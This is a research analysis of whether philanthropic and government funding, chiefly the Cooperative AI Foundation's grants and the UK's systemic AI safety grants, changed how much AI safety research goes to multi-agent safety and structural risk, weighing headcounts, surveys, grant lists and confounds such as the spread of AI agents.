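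The list has no category for structural risk or power concentration. The closest entry is Formation Research, where two people study "lock-in", the danger that a bad arrangement of power becomes permanent. Some governance organisations probably also study these subjects, but the list gives only their total staff.

Assigning each organisation to a single category is particularly misleading for subjects that many people study part-time. If 40 people at an organisation each spend a tenth of their time on multi-agent safety, they contribute 4 full-time equivalents to it, but the headcount would be either 0 or 40, depending on the organisation's label. A funder who wants to measure a shift would do better to ask a fixed group of organisations every year how their staff divide their time.

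### Three editions of one map

A yearly series of "shallow reviews" sorts the field's work into research agendas and gives estimated FTEs, funders and recent outputs for many of them. The reviewers call their work shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spend only an hour or two on each entry. The series began in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, followed by *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. The headcount's compiler co-wrote the 2024 edition, so the two sources are not fully independent.

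Multi-agent work has a different place in each edition.

| Edition | Main entries for multi-agent work | Estimated FTEs | Funders include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "LLM interactions", under evaluations | 4 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) |
| 2024 | Three entries under "Understand cooperation", a part of theory | 21–110 | Cooperative AI Foundation, Polaris Ventures, SFF |
| 2025 | Six entries under a new main heading, "Multi-agent first" | 40–65 | Cooperative AI Foundation, Coefficient Giving, Google DeepMind, SFF |

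The subject moved from part of "theory" to a main heading, but the staff estimates don't show that it grew or that its funders succeeded. The estimates were 21 to 110 people for 2024 and 40 to 65 for 2025, so the number could have roughly tripled or fallen by nearly two thirds. The figure of 4 for 2023 covers only one entry, and that edition also had a separate heading for cooperation under theory. A commenter on the 2023 review noted that this heading suited practical work poorly, which is a good reason to change it regardless of how many people do the work.

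The new heading also covers more than multi-agent safety as Hammond and colleagues define it. Two of its six agendas, with about 20–25 FTEs between them, are about theory and tools for aligning multiple AI systems. The other four are about whose values AI should follow, how it should fit into human institutions, and whether a single agent is the right thing to align. Of the roughly 770 outputs in the 2025 edition's agenda lists, 62 (8%) fall under the six agendas, including 24 (3%) under the two on multiple AI systems.

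The reviewers also changed their search between editions, which is another reason not to subtract one edition's counts from the next. The 2023 edition placed each piece of work in one cluster. In 2024 the reviewers started from the previous list, then searched arXiv, machine-learning conferences and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. They described their inclusion rule as "vibes". By 2025 they had processed every arXiv paper on alignment and a year of Twitter posts, and kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. They also allowed people and papers to appear under several agendas. A wider search and multiple listings would both make a small subject look larger.

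An agenda can seem to end and begin again when its name changes. *Appendices to the live agendas*, which accompanied the 2023 edition, reported that debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, had become "Critiques and ERO". The 2025 map listed "Debate" again. An analyst who matched agendas by name would record that debate had disappeared and then returned, when people may have been working on the same idea throughout.

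The estimates for "iterative alignment", the everyday work of training models to give better answers, show how uncertain the total is. Most of the industry does this work. The reviewers put it at about 1,000 FTEs in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. It is hard to believe that companies halved it in a year. The estimates are close to, or larger than, the headcount's total for all technical safety in 2025. If this training work counts as safety research, multi-agent safety has a much smaller share of the field.

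The funding figures in the maps are also hard to add up. The 2023 edition lists Redwood Research's whole budget of $5.3 million under each of two of its agendas, so a sum would count the money twice. Many entries name a funder without an amount, or give the funder only as "most of the industry". The 2025 edition received funding from Coefficient Giving, which it also lists as a funder of many agendas. Someone evaluating Coefficient's grants should probably have another group check the classifications, though this funding is no reason to distrust them.

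A reader from AE Studio reported that the titles of all three outputs the 2025 map lists for the company were invented, and that a listed critique had a placeholder instead of a link. The other entries may be accurate, but it is safer to open the links before counting outputs.

The maps are more useful for following particular people and groups. In 2023 the Alignment of Complex Systems group had an estimated 4 FTEs studying interactions between language models, with about $300,000 in funding. A year later, the reviewers placed that work in their "graveyard" of inactive agendas. Jan Kulveit, the first person named in the 2023 entry, then became lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which makes a structural argument about states and economies. Part of the group's effort seems to have moved from multi-agent safety to structural risk. The headcount would not show this, since the group counts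 as "interdisciplinary" whichever subject it studies.

The change in the Center on Long-Term Risk's listing is harder to interpret. In 2024 it had its own entry under cooperation, with 10–50 FTEs. In 2025 the reviewers removed that entry and listed the centre under character training, which concerns the personality of a single model. Its researchers may have changed subject, or the reviewers may have noticed a different part of their work. The headcount lists the centre as non-technical, with 5 FTEs.

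Reclassifying the entries from all three editions together would correct for the changing headings, but not for work that the earlier searches missed. It also wouldn't help much with the other two subjects, structural risk and power concentration, because the 2025 edition deliberately omits misuse, policy, strategy and "indirect risk", and so excludes most research on them.

### What three companies published

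Company research is largely missing from grant records, so a map of it can show what researchers do without grants. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A search of the companies' websites and arXiv found 80 papers relevant to developing safe AI. Thirty-one concerned better ways to train models on human feedback, 19 concerned interpretability, and none was mainly about multi-agent safety.

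The count of zero results partly from the method. Delaney and colleagues searched arXiv only for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies, and they put each paper in the single category that fitted best. This excluded Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind that measures how AI agents cooperate. DeepMind also has a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent", which doesn't describe its work in terms of safety. Delaney and colleagues say that the count understates what companies do.

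Finding no papers on a subject in a sample of 80 is also weak evidence that the subject makes up a smaller share of research at companies than elsewhere. If 2% of papers in a large collection concerned multi-agent safety, a random sample of 80 would contain none about one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with the shares of 0.9% and 1.9% in the two conference counts.

The dataset is incomplete. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that published the study, reported 61 papers in its original summary. Fixing an error in the code that had excluded relevant papers raised the total to 80. Commenting on a forum post by Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, the researcher Arthur Conmy reported that the data still missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period.

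*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) can't serve as the "after" measurement because it includes more institutions and years than the original study and defines the subject more broadly. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The broader scope explains why it has nearly 15 times as many papers. Measuring change would require repeating the original search on the same three companies, preferably fixing its gaps in both periods.

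Delaney and colleagues also considered whether companies have reasons to research each subject. They expected companies' incentive to work on multi-agent safety to grow little, since it is hard to know which developer to blame when several systems fail together. But they noted that as companies deploy more agents, they will want those agents to work well with others. If this motive is stronger than Delaney and colleagues expected, companies may publish more on multi-agent safety whether or not anyone offers grants.

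The 2024 study also found no company papers on AI control, but the 2025 shallow review lists all three companies among those working on it. An analyst who used the earlier zero as the counterfactual for later years would have credited funders with all of the companies' later work.

### What experts think deserves more work

Surveys of priorities ask what researchers should work on, and the answers can be nearly the opposite of what researchers actually work on. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. *Importance* was whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. *Tractability* was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying an area's two average ratings gives its "promise" score, which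 has a maximum of 25.

Every area of multi-agent research ranked in the top 30. Tests and measurements for multi-agent systems ranked 7th, multi-agent security 8th, and checking and applying interpretability methods 13th. Yet 24% of the company papers were on interpretability and none were on multi-agent safety. A high score can result from neglect, because $10 million is likely to achieve more where few people have tried the obvious ideas.

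The ranking also depends on very few people. Of 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, and they chose which areas to rate according to their expertise. Only about seven rated each of the leading multi-agent areas, and people who know a subject well may be unusually enthusiastic about it. If one of the seven had given multi-agent security one point less for importance, it would have fallen from 8th to 10th. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas that had too few ratings, so the top 30 come from the remaining 76.

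*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, is larger but asked about risks rather than research. In a Delphi study, participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers, and can then revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. The five they considered most severe over the next five years included competitive dynamics (races between developers or states that lead to unsafe systems) and the centralisation of power. Competitive dynamics are a typical structural risk, and the centralisation of power is close to power concentration.

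The experts gave an average probability of 16.6% that harm from competitive dynamics would be catastrophic if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Even with practical countermeasures, they put the probability above 10% for both power centralisation and environmental harm. These figures measure how worried the experts were about each risk, not how much research it receives. Environmental harm, for example, has no entry in the 2025 map of agendas.

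Opinion surveys can still help estimate what would have happened without targeted funding, because they can detect interest before a funder acts on it. O'Brien and colleagues collected their ratings between December 2024 and March 2025, before Schmidt Sciences and others issued their 2026 call on multi-agent safety. Experts already rated the subject highly, so interest in it had risen without money from that call. Some of the research that follows the call would probably have happened anyway. However, smaller funders such as the Cooperative AI Foundation were already active and may have encouraged some of the earlier interest.

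A single survey can't show when interest in a topic rose, or how fast. That would require asking the same people the same questions before and after a funding call, including questions about topics that received no targeted money. It would also help to ask what they had worked on during the past year and who had paid for it. If interest rose among people without a grant and their work then changed, that would be good evidence of a background trend.

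## Multi-agent safety and the Cooperative AI Foundation

Funders have targeted multi-agent safety for longer than they have targeted structural risk or power concentration. The longest-running programme belongs to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. It made its first grants in 2021, before companies began widely selling AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by browsing the web or writing code. This early start makes it only slightly easier to separate the effect of the funding on research from the effect of agents, because ten of the twelve grants the foundation had listed by the end of 2024 began in 2023 or 2024, just as agents were becoming products.

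### From a workshop to a $10 million call

Researchers held the first Cooperative AI workshop in 2020 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, before the Cooperative AI Foundation had made any grants. The foundation has a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder. The foundation calls this money an endowment, but it arrives in yearly instalments. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) records £1.95 million as one instalment of a four-year pledge.

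| Year | Main events |
|---|---|
| 2020 | First Cooperative AI workshop |
| 2021 | First two grants, to Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford |
| 2022 | Online seminars |
| 2023 | £1.8 million in new grants, first summer school, Melting Pot contest |
| 2024 | £657,000 in new grants, Concordia contest, PhD fellowship opens |
| 2025 | *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, first PhD fellows, narrower grant call |
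| 2026 | Second group of PhD fellows, joint call for up to $10 million |

The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists no spending on grants to institutions in 2022, £1.80 million in 2023 and £750,100 in 2024. The foundation normally records grants in the year it offers them, so the 2023 figure includes money for research that runs into 2025. An analyst who compared the years before and after 2021 would count 2021 and 2022 as funded years, although only two groups had grants then.

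Grants fell in 2024 even though the Cooperative AI Foundation had money to spend. It had expected to commit up to £1.57 million that year if enough good proposals came in. According to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), it received just over 350 applications and funded three, with revisions pending on two more. It ended the year with £2.7 million in reserve.

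So in 2024 the foundation was short of projects it wanted to fund. Perhaps few researchers were ready to do this kind of work, in which case a larger budget would have changed little. Or the foundation may have described the subject too loosely and attracted proposals on other things. It seems to have favoured the second explanation, at least in part. For *Research Grants 2025*, it described the research it wanted more specifically and added a track for people early in their careers.

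In February 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, whose lead author, Lewis Hammond, is its research director. The report gave other funders a definition of the subject and a list of dangers they could use. Sixteen months later the foundation opened a much larger call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in the other (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). If every winner received the maximum for its tier, the $10 million would pay for 10 large projects or 33 small ones.

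The funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026, but on 5 December the Cooperative AI Foundation's website still listed none. The funders may have told the applicants privately, but outsiders cannot yet check who won or what the winners worked on before.

### The test of whether markets would do the work

Reviewers of the joint call consider "philanthropic fit". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that this means checking whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Few funders have selection criteria that address so directly whether a problem would be solved without philanthropic funding.

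The funders expect market forces to solve some problems of multi-agent systems. A company whose own agents interfere with each other loses money, so it has a reason to fix the problem. When agents from several companies cause a failure together, the losses may fall on others, and no single company can prevent the failure. The research agenda in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is consistent with this reasoning. It excludes commercial products and solutions that depend on one party controlling all the agents.

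However, the test covers only part of the counterfactual, because a professor might do the same project with a government grant, or with no grant at all, even if no company would. The foundation's older criterion of neglectedness is broader: reviewers consider whether the work is "likely to be done anyway". Both criteria require a forecast, and applicants have an interest in persuading reviewers that nobody else will do the work.

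The funders could check their forecasts by asking reviewers to estimate, for each proposal, the chance that a company would publish similar work within three years, and later looking at what companies published on the subjects of the rejected proposals. If companies published about as often on the subjects that reviewers expected them to neglect as on the others, the test did not identify market failures. Because companies don't publish all their work, this check would probably make the reviewers look more accurate than they were.

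The agenda also has a rule against relabelling. Schmidt Sciences excludes any project whose main product is a system that performs better at some task and whose safety analysis is secondary, "regardless of framing". This should stop the crudest relabelling, but it does less to prevent the funding of suitable safety projects that researchers had already planned and would have done anyway.

Researchers must also work with realistic agents. The funders exclude simple games, such as repeated choices between cooperating and defecting, unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to advanced agents with tools and memory. They also exclude AI that helps people negotiate with one another. The foundation had previously funded both kinds of research. "Cooperative AI" and "multi-agent safety" therefore overlap only partly, and the size of any measured shift depends on which of them an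 analyst counts.

### What the grantees worked on before

The foundation described 17 grants in two lists, last updated in December 2024 and July 2025. The table sorts the grants by the fields in which the recipients were already established. The sorting is rough because it relies on the recipients' best-known work and the foundation's project descriptions, not on a comparison of the recipients' papers before and after the grant. The totals use approximate exchange rates.

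| Earlier field | Recipients | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory and collective choice | Conitzer; Halpern; Gerstgrasser and Parkes; Procaccia; Chakraborty and Wellman | 5 | $1.3 million |
| Multi-agent learning | Foerster and Schroeder de Witt; Khan; Barfuss; Jaques and Levine; Vinitsky | 5 | $1.0 million |
| Human judgement and cooperation | Gerstenberg and Sadigh; Kleiman-Weiner | 2 | $0.8 million |
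| AI safety and other machine learning | Hadfield-Menell; Taylor; Doshi-Velez | 3 | $0.4 million |
| Peace and security research | Hatz; the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | 2 | $0.1 million |

People from game theory, collective choice and multi-agent learning received 10 of the 17 grants and nearly two thirds of the money. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Collective choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences, and multi-agent learning is the study of systems that learn while the systems around them also learn.

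The grants to game theorists mostly paid for work applying their existing methods to AI. The largest grant, $500,000 from 2021 to 2025, helped Vincent Conitzer set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon to study how AI systems can avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation. This is probably the best example of the foundation creating something new. Conitzer's group accounted for 8 of the 11 full-time equivalents under multi-agent alignment in the September 2025 headcount. But the grant averaged $125,000 a year, which would not pay eight people, so other funders or the university must have covered most of the cost.

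The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Ariel Procaccia's project at Harvard $233,264 to study ways to make one AI system serve a group of people whose preferences conflict. One method ranks the possible actions by each person's preferences and treats the rankings as votes. Another chooses the behaviour that maximises the product of everyone's benefits. If one option gives two people benefits of 9 and 1 and another gives them 4 and 4, this method chooses the second because its product is higher (16 against 9), even though its sum is lower (8 against 10). Procaccia's field had long studied such rules, but applying them to AI alignment was new. The project involves many people but only one AI system, so it falls outside multi-agent safety as Hammond and colleagues define it.

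The other three grants in this group look more like continuations. Joseph Halpern at Cornell is working on a formal definition of intention, including the shared intentions of a group. Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes studied games in which a leader commits to a strategy and everyone else responds. Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman are building measures of how cooperative AI agents are, and plan to include agents that run on language models. Safety researchers could use those measures directly, but so could people interested only in making agents more useful.

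In multi-agent learning, the foundation's funding seems to have produced more of the same kind of research, sooner. The foundation paid for the first postdoctoral researcher in Jakob Foerster's new group at Oxford, which it says helped the group "to scale faster". Akbir Khan received £10,000 to test existing methods for influencing how an opponent learns and to extend them to more complex games. Wolfram Barfuss's grant on "collective cooperative intelligence" began in 2023, but he had given a seminar with almost the same title in May 2022. However, the foundation organised that seminar, so it may have encouraged Barfuss before funding him.

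Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine turned from more general work on learning agents to negotiation and deception by language models. The change fits the foundation's aims, but many machine-learning researchers turned to language models in 2023, when the models were improving quickly. The grant may therefore have determined only which aspect of language models Jaques and Levine studied.

The grants for research on human judgement funded the use of established methods in a new area. Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh had a $500,000 grant to study how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another. Their project builds on models in which people work out physical causes by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Max Kleiman-Weiner's project examines how norms emerge among AI agents that share a limited resource. His project is easier to connect to the danger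 of many agents competing for the same thing.

The peace and security grants went to the people furthest from computer science. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid 639,830 Swedish kronor for Sophia Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research at Uppsala, to measure AI systems' capacity for coercion. It paid another 373,000 kronor for a SIPRI study of how interacting agents could affect international security. The two grants totaled only about $100,000. Hatz already led a working group on international AI governance, so even she was not new to working on AI.

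The grants funded extensions of existing research towards AI much more often than complete changes of subject. This can still be a good result, because a game theorist who starts to study AI agents joins AI safety from outside and takes nobody away from interpretability or evaluations. But these extensions are also the change the researchers were most likely to make without a grant, because their fields were among the most relevant to AI agents once the agents existed.

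Some of the younger researchers came from within AI safety. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow* (2024) reports that one of the first PhD fellows was already a student at that safety centre. At least four of the 14 fellows chosen for 2026 had been through a safety training programme or worked with a safety group. One had studied how to monitor a single model's written reasoning before turning to coordination among agents. This would count as displacement if the fellowship prompted the move, but the fellow's biography suggests that the move came before the fellowship.

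The foundation also draws on a small group of people. Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques both advise it and receive its grants, and three of the 14 fellows have a grantee as a supervisor. Experts make useful advisers, and their students are natural applicants. But because of this overlap, anyone measuring growth by counting grants, fellowships and advisers will count some research groups two or three times.

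### Motivation, contest entries and applications

The foundation's most quoted indicator is that 74% of attendees at its 2024 summer school reported more motivation afterwards to pursue a career in cooperative AI, or about 34 of the 46 if everyone answered. Most had just begun a PhD on a related subject or hoped to begin one soon, and all had given up four days to attend. Students who arrived fully committed could not report much of an increase, so the figure could understate the school's value. However, it measures how attendees felt after an enjoyable event, not what they went on to study.

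Attendance at the summer school has not grown steadily. About 50 people came in 2023 and 46 in 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) reports more than 65, and its *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) reports 45. The organisers set the number of places, so these changes are weak evidence of whether interest rose or fell.

Contest entries are even harder to compare from year to year. The 2023 Melting Pot contest used simulated games to test whether agents could cooperate with partners they had not met, and received 672 submissions from 117 teams. The 2024 Concordia contest used language models in worlds described in text, and received 878 submissions from 197 participants. Submissions rose by 31%, but the number of people may have fallen, because the 2023 count is of teams. If those teams had two members on average, 234 people entered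 in 2023, compared with 197 in 2024. Only 15 Concordia entries beat the organisers' best baseline agent.

A contest can also attract people who want a prize or a line on their CV and never return to the subject. The foundation said its primary goal for Concordia was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models. To test whether it did, the foundation could compare the participants' papers from before and after the contest.

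Applications for the PhD fellowship are the most promising indicator, because nobody limits how many people apply. The Cooperative AI Foundation received 150 applications for the first group of fellows. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 for the second and gives the increase as 35%, but an increase from 150 to 240 is 60%. An increase of 35% would imply about 178 applications in the first round. The foundation may have used a different count for the first year, perhaps one that included incomplete applications, or it may have miscalculated.

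Even if the 60% figure is correct, it doesn't show how many applicants wanted to work on the subject. The foundation judged only 45 of the first 150 applications (30%) relevant and of high quality. If the same share of the second set of 240 met that standard, the number of good applications rose to 72, but if only 19% did, it stayed at about 45. AI safety papers in the history dataset increased by 74% in 2025, so the fellowship's 60% rise in applications may only have kept pace with the field, or fallen slightly behind.

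The foundation could also compare fellows from the first round with rejected applicants. It offered places to 16 people, which leaves about 29 good applicants without one. With groups this small, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more in later research topics, and Madsen and Nielsen found a gap less than a third that size in Britain. Still, the foundation could learn whether the 29 finished their doctorates on cooperation anyway. Eight of the 16 fellows received the full funding package and the other eight received only other benefits, so over several rounds the foundation might also learn how much the money adds to the effect of being a fellow.

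The foundation doesn't claim that any of these figures proves a shift. Tilli (2025) explains in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many funded projects had not finished, so the report concentrates on activities and the reasons for expecting them to help. Tilli does claim "many early indications" of promise, growing momentum among researchers and more openness among policymakers. The summary contains no estimate of how many people would have worked on cooperation without the foundation. In their accounts for 2024, the trustees likewise described their reporting as mainly an assessment of short-term execution.

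The best-documented success in those accounts is in policy. The foundation helped draft the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and it reports that the list of risks in later drafts included most of its additions on multi-agent risks. This could eventually affect research, because a company that must assess a risk needs people who understand it. An analysis of the foundation's grants would miss this effect, though, because it would come from the work of the foundation's own staff.

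### The spread of AI agents

The deployment of AI agents, rather than targeted funding, could explain any growth in multi-agent safety research since 2024. Companies have begun to deploy agents that act for their users, and problems that were once hypothetical now occur in products. Researchers would have noticed these problems without a funder's help. In Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the funders give the arrival of agents as the reason for their call and expect millions of agents from different organisations to interact soon.

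The spread of agents is a *confound* because it affects both the funding and the research, and so makes them rise together even if neither causes the other. It has changed what the foundation does. None of the seven seminars the foundation lists from 2022 has language models in its title. Its 2023 contest used agents trained by trial and error in simulated games, but contestants a year later worked with language models. In April 2026 a seminar speaker presented a method for detecting collusion among agents. If the foundation's programme followed the technology, researchers who never had a grant probably did too.

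According to the funders, most current uses involve a team of agents that one party directs. Commercial interest will therefore probably draw researchers more to making such teams work than to studying conflict or collusion between agents that belong to unrelated parties. A funder who concentrates on conflict or collusion has a better chance of supporting work that the market neglects. Analysts also should not assume that all multi-agent research would have grown at the same rate without grants.

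Other funders also make the effect of the Cooperative AI Foundation's funding harder to isolate. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* offers money for multi-agent security, and its earlier grants supported methods for detecting collusion and PhD research on multi-agent safety at Oxford. It lists Chandler Smith of the Cooperative AI Foundation as a grantee. A rise in papers could come from both programmes, and either may have made some researchers' work possible.

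### The case for a funding effect and the case against

The best argument that the foundation affected research is that it began in 2021, when there was little commercial reason to study how advanced AI agents would treat one another. It helped establish two laboratories, ran contests that gave researchers a common set of tests, and taught the subject to about 200 people at four summer schools (fewer if some came twice). A researcher who became interested in agents in 2025 could therefore find supervisors, benchmarks and a reading list. Without them, that researcher might have worked on agent products or the safety of single models instead.

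The foundation may also have influenced other funders' spending. The funders of the $10 million call name its 2025 report as one of three papers that inspired them. The call offers up to $10 million, almost three times the value of the 17 listed grants, so if the report was decisive, it could turn out to be the foundation's most effective project. But the other two papers came from Google DeepMind and ARIA, which are funding the call and had reached similar concerns independently. The foundation also helped organise the call, so the acknowledgement is not an independent judgement of its influence.

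However, researchers were interested in the subject before the funding arrived. They organised the first workshop in 2020, and the funders trace the ideas behind their call to work by Marvin Minsky in 1986 and others since. Most grantees already had a suitable research subject. The grants were small, and when the foundation offered more money in 2024, it found only three proposals it was willing to fund. Multi-agent safety still made up only 0.9% and 1.9% of safety papers in the two conference counts, so any effect on the distribution of research has been modest.

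The point about the 2020 workshop is weaker than it looks. Allan Dafoe, who chaired the foundation until May 2025, was also the first-named author of an early paper on cooperative AI that the funders cite. The people who promoted the idea and the people who funded it overlapped from the beginning. What happened in 2020 may therefore show the founders' influence without their grants. If so, a comparison that starts in 2021 would wrongly treat some of that influence as background trend.

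The foundation probably made a real difference to a small group of researchers, especially through its early grants, made when nobody else had much reason to fund such work. The evidence that it changed multi-agent safety's share of the whole field is weak, because neither the foundation's indicators nor its list of grants includes a comparison that could show such an effect.

### Comparing cooperation research with other multi-agent work

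A better test would compare research on cooperation and conflict between AI systems with other multi-agent research, before and after 2021. Both should benefit from the spread of agents, but only the first received the foundation's money. The conference counts don't allow this comparison because each puts multi-agent safety into a single category. Somebody would have to collect the papers from about 2016 onwards and sort them by hand.

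Suppose the readers found that papers on cooperation rose from 100 to 400 a year, while other multi-agent papers rose from 1,000 to 3,000. The second group started ten times as large, so the two should be compared by growth rate. Other multi-agent papers tripled, and the same growth would have taken cooperation to 300 papers, 100 fewer than the actual number. If the foundation's grantees and fellows wrote only 20 of the 400, at least 80 of the 100 extra papers need another explanation, such as the indirect influence of the foundation's contests and reports or a separate rise in interest.

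The year in which cooperation pulled ahead would help to distinguish the explanations:

- **Before 2021.** The lead would point to the founders' early advocacy or to a trend that was already under way.
- **In 2022 or 2023.** Only the two earliest grants, the seminars and the first events could have contributed much, and agents were not yet a large commercial influence. This would be the most persuasive pattern for the foundation.
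- **From 2024.** Papers from the 2023 grants would be appearing just as agents spread, so the date alone would not separate the two.

The estimate also depends on which field cooperation research is compared with. Research on coordinating robots or traffic has gained less from language models, so using it as the comparison would attribute some of the growth caused by language models to the foundation. Research on teams of agents that write software has probably gained more than cooperation research, so using it could hide a real effect. An analyst could report both results as a range. If cooperation research grew faster than even the research on software-writing agents, the case that funding had an effect would be much stronger.

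A closer comparison for the 2026 call is AI that helps people cooperate, for example by mediating a dispute. Some of the same researchers work on it, and language models have made it easier too. The foundation paid $213,707 for one such project, on negotiations in humanitarian crises, but the joint call excludes this kind of work. If the call redirects researchers, then among those who do both, work on interacting agents should grow faster than work on AI mediation. The comparison is imperfect because the foundation still gives mediation some support. It says that in August 2026, two months after the call opened, it published the conclusions of a workshop on AI for democracy.

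## Structural risk and the UK's systemic safety grants

The British government's Systemic AI Safety Grants are the nearest thing to a targeted programme on structural risk. The UK AI Safety Institute, which later became the AI Security Institute, opened the call in October 2024 and chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications. Between one and ten of the 20 concern structural risk, depending on how the term is defined. Multi-agent safety is easier to measure because people agree on its central cases.

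### What the institute wanted

The UK AI Safety Institute's applicant guide, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), defines systemic AI safety as the attempt to safeguard societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of deploying AI. Model safety means trying to make the models themselves safer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates the difference with the example of misinformation. Helping people to trust legitimate digital content was in scope, but training a model to make fewer factual errors was not.

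The institute hoped to "establish a field of research" and to fund groups it barely knew or had underestimated. It therefore wanted to attract people from outside AI safety, which would avoid displacement. It planned to judge the first phase mainly by whether it found promising directions for larger grants and whether the grantees developed a shared understanding of the subject. A programme could meet both criteria without changing any subject's share of safety research.

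In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also presented the grants as a way to build public trust and so speed up AI adoption. That aim probably favours projects that make AI dependable in hospitals or councils over projects that study whether institutions should rely on it so much.

The Computer Weekly report *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the budget as £4 million at first, rising to £8.5 million. The initial £4 million would cover exactly 20 grants at the £200,000 maximum. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, more than 150 outside reviewers reduced the applications to a shortlist of 82. An expert panel assessed the shortlist, and the institute made the final choice.

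The 62 shortlisted applicants who missed out would make a good but small comparison group. With one lead researcher per project, comparing them with the 20 winners would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations, almost three times the gap that Madsen and Nielsen found in Britain. The guide also said that the institute might choose part of the shortlist at random, but the institute's account of the selection doesn't mention a lottery, so there may not have been one. A lottery would remove selection bias, but it would also dilute the measured effect, because most applicants it chose still wouldn't win grants. Suppose a lottery sent 20 of 40 equally good applications to the panel. At the actual success rate of about one in four, five would win grants. If a grant moved a researcher's topic score by 0.4, the average difference between the two groups of 20 would be only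 0.1.

### Structural, systemic and resilient

"Structural", "systemic" and "societal resilience" have different meanings, though people use them almost interchangeably. "Structural" describes the cause of a risk. "Systemic", in the institute's sense, describes attempts to reduce risk by acting on society rather than on the model. "Resilience" is the ability to withstand harm, whatever caused it.

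A hostile group that spreads faked videos during a riot is misusing AI, so the risk isn't structural. Helping police and broadcasters cope with the videos is still systemic safety work, and it makes society more resilient. If competition pushes every bank to hand its trading to AI, the risk is structural even if each system works as its owner intended, and a regulator's research on it would also be systemic safety work. A study of why states race to build unsafe systems concerns structural risk, but few people would call it resilience research.

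Structural risk is also hard to separate from multi-agent safety. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, classes the gradual loss of human control as multi-agent but ties it to structural weakness in society.

The institute's call gave some clearly structural questions as examples, including how the structure of the AI market affects systemic risk, how insurers could price AI risks, and how to encourage AI that makes workers more valuable instead of replacing them. But the institute preferred projects that looked two to five years ahead and was less interested in highly advanced AI, which many structural arguments are about. Few of the winning projects addressed these questions. Researchers may have proposed little work of this kind, or reviewers may have preferred other proposals. The list of rejected applications would help show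 which, but only the institute and its partners hold it.

### One list, several counts

Based on the definition of structural risk, the table classifies the 20 projects by whether the harm they address would still occur if every AI system worked as intended and nobody misused one. The classification uses the projects' titles and the institute's short descriptions.

| Main subject | Projects | What they study |
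|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | 3 | Workplaces; AI agents in competitive and cooperative games; cooperation among generative agents |
| Resilience of a sector or public service | 10 | Health, investment, courts, local government, telecoms, high-hazard industry, self-driving vehicles, operators' skills, incident investigation, public order |
| Ordinary reliability, security or privacy | 6 | Agents that operate computers, confidential use of models, hard choices, content checking, wearable devices, locating people from images |
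| Unclear | 1 | "Building Resilience and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Navigation" |

Someone who had read the full proposals would probably reclassify several projects. The Ulster University project on AI agents in judicial decisions is grouped with the courts, but it might study what happens to justice when judges defer to an AI that works well, which would make it structural. With only 20 projects, each reclassification changes a category's share by 5 percentage points.

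A narrow definition of structural risk would exclude the two projects on groups of agents, because they already count as multi-agent safety. That leaves Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London on how workplaces can counter systemic risks. Even this project may not qualify, since it seems to consist partly of training union workers to deal with AI risks.

A broad definition would include any project on how AI systems interact or how AI affects an institution, a workforce or public information, even if a faulty or misused system triggers the harm. It would add the projects on courts, local government, telecoms, operators' skills, incident investigation, public order and content checking.

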